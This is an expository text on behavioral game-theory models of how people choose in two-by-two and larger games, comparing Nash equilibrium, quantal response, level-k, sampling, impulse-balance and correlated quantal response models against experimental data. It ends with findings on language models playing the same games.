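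For example, suppose people choose the first action 90 percent of the time, even though it pays a dollar less than the second. Let the second action's error be uniform between −$10 and $10. Let the first action's error be $2 higher, minus $20 whenever that sum would exceed $10. Both errors then have the same distribution, with an average of zero. Nine times out of ten, the first action's error is $2 higher, which outweighs the missing dollar, so the player chooses the first action. The model therefore fits the 90 percent figure, but it could have fit any other percentage equally well.

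Haile and colleagues concluded that testing the idea requires further assumptions about the errors, not that the idea is wrong. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed two such assumptions in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005): players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and they choose an action more often when its payoff rises. The logit formula satisfies both.

In the game with the 320-cent prize, these assumptions allow only 19 percent of all possible pairs of frequencies. Top is the better action only if q is above 1/8, and right is the better action only if p is above 1/2. Any equilibrium in which both players favour their better action must therefore have p between 1/2 and 1 and q between 1/8 and 1/2. The observed pair, p = 0.96 and q = 0.16, lies in this region.

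Requiring the same λ for both players reduces the region to a curve that does not include the observed pair. As λ rises from zero, the predicted probability of top climbs from 50 percent to a maximum of about 85 percent near λ = 0.03, then falls back towards 50, so no single λ gives the observed 96 percent. Separate values of 0.28 for the row player and 0.045 for the column player match both frequencies exactly, but this is no evidence for the model, because it uses two parameters to fit two frequencies. In 2000, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber also found that a single λ fit other versions of matching pennies poorly and proposed separate values.

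A better test is to estimate λ in some games and use it to predict choices in others. If the estimate varies greatly from game to game, a forecaster with no earlier data on similar games doesn't know which value to use.

### Level-k reasoning

Quantal response equilibrium still assumes that players correctly anticipate how often the other will choose each action, which is a strong assumption for strangers who play only once. Level-k models assume instead that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, usually with equal probabilities. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on.

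In the game with the 320-cent prize, a level-1 row player expects left and right equally often. Top then earns 180 cents on average and bottom 60, so this player chooses top. A level-2 column player expects top and chooses right. A level-1 column player is indifferent between left and right, so a level-2 row player also expects each equally often and chooses top. Two level-2 players therefore choose top and right, an outcome that should occur 81 percent of the time given the observed choice frequencies. With the 44-cent prize, the same reasoning predicts bottom and left, which is again the most common outcome.

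Higher levels don't help here because the predictions cycle. In the first game, a level-3 row player expects right and switches to bottom, and the cycle continues from there. A model with a single level also gives some actions probability zero, so researchers usually combine levels with random mistakes or assume that players have different levels.

### Twelve games in Bonn

Repeated play lets people learn, so it should suit equilibrium models better. *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) compared five models on twelve two-by-two games, each with a single, fully mixed equilibrium. The 864 subjects, mostly economics and law students in Bonn, formed 108 separate groups of eight. Each subject played one game for 200 rounds against changing opponents. Subjects saw both players' payoffs and learned their opponent's choice after every round.

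Six of the games had constant total payoffs. Each of the other six came from one of these by adding a constant to the row player's payoffs in the right column and to the column player's payoffs in the upper row. Games 1 and 7 are such a pair:

| | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 7, left | Game 7, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 | 10, 12 | 4, 22 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 | 9, 9 | 14, 8 |

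The added 4 points don't change either player's best responses, so both games have the same Nash equilibrium, with probability 1/11 (0.091) on up and 10/11 (0.909) on left. Quantal response equilibrium is also the same in both games for any given λ, because it depends only on differences between the expected payoffs of a player's own actions.

The other three models describe how people might respond to experience.

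In *action-sampling equilibrium*, a player remembers seven of the opponents' past choices and chooses the best response to them. In game 1, up is better only if all seven remembered choices were left, because left must make up more than 10/11 of the sample. So up has probability p = q⁷, where q is the probability of left. Left is better only if all seven remembered choices were down, so q = (1 − p)⁷. The solution is p = 0.057 and q = 0.664.

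In *payoff-sampling equilibrium*, a player remembers what each action earned on six occasions and chooses the one with the higher total. Sample sizes of seven and six fitted the data best in the original analysis.

*Impulse balance equilibrium* involves no best responses. After each round, a player who could have earned more from the other action feels an impulse towards it, in proportion to the missed payoff. In equilibrium, the average impulses in the two directions are equal. Losses count double, and a loss is anything below what the player could have guaranteed with a single action. To get this effect, the model halves the part of each payoff above the guaranteed amount. In game 1, the row player can guarantee 9 by choosing down. A row player who chooses up when the opponent chooses right feels an impulse of 9.5 towards down, and one who chooses down when the opponent chooses left feels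 an impulse of 0.5 towards up. The row player's impulses balance when

9.5 p(1 − q) = 0.5(1 − p)q.

The column player's impulses balance when 5pq = 0.5(1 − p)(1 − q). Together with the row player's balance condition, this gives p = 0.068 and q = 0.580 without estimating any parameters.

The table compares the predictions for up and left with the average frequencies. The last two columns give the squared distance, which is the sum of the squared errors for up and left. The predictions for quantal response equilibrium use λ = 1.05 per payoff point, an estimate that Gair, Iyer and Velu (2021), in *Probabilistic choice models*, take from the correction described below.

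| | Game 1: up, left | Game 7: up, left | Distance, game 1 | Distance, game 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0.213 | 0.133 |
| Nash | 9%, 91% | 9%, 91% | 0.048 | 0.122 |
| Quantal response | 4%, 64% | 4%, 64% | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Action sampling | 6%, 66% | 6%, 66% | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Payoff sampling | 7%, 64% | 6%, 69% | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Impulse balance | 7%, 58% | 10%, 63% | 0.012 | 0.006 |
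| **Observed** | **7.9%, 69.0%** | **14.1%, 56.4%** | | |

In game 1, Nash equilibrium predicts accurately how often players choose up but poorly how often they choose left. Overall, it still predicts much better than giving each action an equal chance. In game 7, it does barely better. The other four models are far closer to the observed choices in both games.

None of the models explains why subjects chose up more often and left less often in game 7 than in game 1. The change is too large to be chance variation among the groups. Three of the models predict no change, payoff sampling predicts a change in the wrong direction for both players, and impulse balance correctly predicts the direction for up but not for left. Subjects may have been trying to cooperate, since they moved toward up and right, the pair of actions with the largest total payoff in game 7, 26 points. Selten and Chmura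 report that subjects in a pilot game with variable totals often said they had tried to cooperate.

### The correction and the reply

The original article scored each model by the squared distance between its predictions and the observed choice frequencies in each group, averaged over the groups and then over the games. It ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash equilibrium. But the calculations contained errors. The quantal response predictions used λ = 8.84, which is so high that they were almost the same as the Nash predictions.

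In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) corrected the errors and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst, while the other four models fit about equally well. An earlier version, *A Correction and Re-Examination of 'Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games'* (2009), calls it surprising that four such different models are so close in accuracy.

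Brunner, Camerer and Goeree also questioned whether impulse balance works because it balances impulses, since it is the only one of the five models with loss aversion built in. When they added loss aversion to the quantal response model and the two sampling models and tested them on earlier experiments, all three did better than impulse balance.

Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) replied under the same title. They accepted the corrections and agreed that Nash equilibrium performs worst, but argued that the other four do not perform quite equally well. In their tests over all 108 groups, both sampling models did significantly better than quantal response equilibrium, and no test favoured quantal response over any of the other three. Impulse balance was better than the sampling models in games with variable totals and worse in games with constant totals. They also found that adding loss aversion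 to the sampling models made them less accurate on the Bonn data, although it had worked in the earlier experiments.

The reply's more important point for a forecaster is that the parameter estimates vary widely. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree had estimated the parameters four times, using different sets of two-by-two games with and without loss aversion. The estimates of λ ran from 0, where the model predicts only equal probabilities, to 3.62, and the best sample size for action sampling ran from 1 to 12. Someone predicting a new game would have to choose a value before seeing the data, which Nash equilibrium and impulse balance don't require.

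Not every behavioral model predicts choices better than Nash equilibrium. Gair and colleagues tried five more models on most of the Bonn games, and two did worse than Nash. Two others appeared to do very well, but Gair and colleagues scored them on the beliefs that would explain the subjects' choices. When scored on the choices themselves, neither did better than quantal response equilibrium.

### Predicting how people play the first time

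Most real forecasts are about people who have not practised the game for 200 rounds. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play* (2019), Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang studied how people play three-by-three games for the first time. One task was to predict which action people would choose most often. Level-1 reasoning was hard to beat among existing models, even though it ignores the other player's payoffs.

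Fudenberg and Liang then trained a machine-learning algorithm on the same games and looked at the games where it was right and the level-1 model was wrong. In many of them, the action with the highest average payoff was risky, and people tended to choose another action whose payoff was almost as high on average but varied less. Adding one parameter for risk aversion to the level-1 model corrected many of these mistakes. On a further set of games designed by an algorithm, a decision tree that chose between two economic models for each game predicted best.

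In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used a much larger data set and predicted how often people choose each action. They generated 2,416 two-by-two games and recruited 4,900 people online. Each person played 20 games, with a new partner each time and no feedback, which gave 93,460 decisions.

They measured each model by its completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over random guessing that it attains:

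completeness = (error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − smallest achievable error).

If random guessing has an average squared error of 0.06, the best achievable error is 0.01 and a model's error is 0.03, the model's completeness is (0.06 − 0.03)/(0.06 − 0.01) = 60 percent. Nobody knows the smallest achievable error exactly, so Zhu and colleagues used the error of a neural network trained on the same games. A more accurate network would lower every model's completeness.

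| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2 with noise that varies by game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, with levels and noise that vary by game | 97% |
| Neural network | 100% |

In the level-1 model, a player treats the other player's two actions as equally likely. The player averages their own payoffs for each action, with some dislike of risk, and usually chooses the better one. This model has only two fitted parameters and doesn't use the other player's payoffs, but it achieves four-fifths of the possible improvement. Someone predicting first-time play could look at the player's own average payoffs before computing any equilibrium.

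The two models above 90 percent are more complex than their names suggest, because each contains neural networks that take the payoff matrix as input and set the amount of noise for that game. Zhu and colleagues looked for the features of games that made people's choices noisier and combined them into an index of complexity. In a second experiment, people took longer over games with a higher index and were less sure of their answers, though the correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24. All the models were scored on games not used to fit them, so the extra flexibility of these two can't by itself explain their higher scores.

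The 22 percent for Nash equilibrium doesn't apply to games like matching pennies, which have only a mixed equilibrium, because Zhu and colleagues used only types of game with at least one pure equilibrium. When payoffs are drawn at random, about one two-by-two game in eight has only a mixed equilibrium.

The score also heavily penalizes pure predictions. If 75 percent of people choose the equilibrium action, predicting 100 percent is off by 25 points, the same error as random guessing, which predicts 50 percent. Nash equilibrium would then have a completeness of zero for this game, even though it correctly predicts the most common action. A forecaster who only needs the most likely choice may find Nash equilibrium more useful than a completeness of 22 percent suggests.

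### Adding correlation to quantal response

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that the two players choose independently. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) drops this assumption. It starts from correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by departing from the action they are told to play, and allows small gains up to a limit called the slack.

Let ρᵢⱼ be the probability of row i together with column j. For each row i, the condition is

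Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ(aₖⱼ − aᵢⱼ) ≤ γᵢ for every other row k,

where γᵢ is the slack for row i. The column player has similar conditions. Many distributions usually satisfy them, and the model selects the one with the highest entropy, the one closest to equal probabilities. If every slack is zero, the result is a correlated equilibrium, and if the slacks are large enough, every pair of actions is equally likely.

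The new model fitted the Bonn data better on average than quantal response equilibrium or Nash equilibrium. Zhao and colleagues measured error as the avoidable part of the logarithmic penalty, which averaged 0.0040 over the twelve games for the new model, 0.0093 for quantal response equilibrium and 0.0847 for Nash equilibrium. Quantal response equilibrium was more accurate than the new model in games 3, 4 and 5. In game 3, its error was 0.0002, compared with 0.0261 for the new model.

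The comparison favours the new model because it has more parameters. It has one slack for each action of each player, so four in a two-by-two game, whereas quantal response equilibrium has only λ. The data for one game contain only three independent frequencies, fewer than the model's four parameters, although the conditions on the slacks still prevent it from fitting every possible set of frequencies.

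Zhao and colleagues also report a version with the same slack for every action, which makes the comparison fairer. Its average error was 0.0072, still below that of quantal response equilibrium, but it was more accurate in only six games, less accurate in five and tied in one. They fitted and judged all the models on the same data and describe the results as in-sample fit, so we don't know whether the new model would predict a new game any better.

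It is also unclear where correlation would come from in this experiment, because the subjects chose at the same time and had no shared signal. Some of it may come only from averaging over groups that behaved differently.

### Language models as players

Zhao and colleagues also collected 201,600 decisions by language models on the twelve Bonn games. The main text describes the players as GPT-5.x models, but the appendix lists six OpenAI models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 families, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each decision came from a separate request that showed both players' payoffs and asked for one action without an explanation. Unlike the students in Bonn, the models had no earlier rounds to learn from.

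| Players | Cases | Error, correlated model | Error, quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and humans | 12 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| AI and AI | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Humans and AI | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The difference between the two columns is small compared with the difference between humans and AI. Both equilibrium models fit the language models' choices very badly. The error of quantal response equilibrium is about 26 times as large for pairs of AI players as for pairs of humans, even with λ fitted separately to each case. A model developed to describe people may not describe language models.

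Quantal response equilibrium did better in the human–AI cases, but no human played against an AI. Zhao and colleagues constructed these cases by multiplying human players' choice frequencies by those of AI players. The two sets of choices are therefore independent, as quantal response equilibrium assumes.

They also had the language models play seven games with three, five or seven actions each. The correlated model fitted better in 111 of 147 cases, quantal response equilibrium fitted better in 24, and the other 12 were too close to call. Sixteen of the 24 came from a single five-by-five game. Others came from a three-by-three game with one pure equilibrium, which GPT-5 models playing each other reached 98 or 99 percent of the time. Quantal response equilibrium can describe such play with a very high λ, while the correlated model still spreads some probability over other outcomes.

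*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma. It did poorly in the battle of the sexes, where it failed to take turns with a partner who alternated between the two options. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's choice before making its own.
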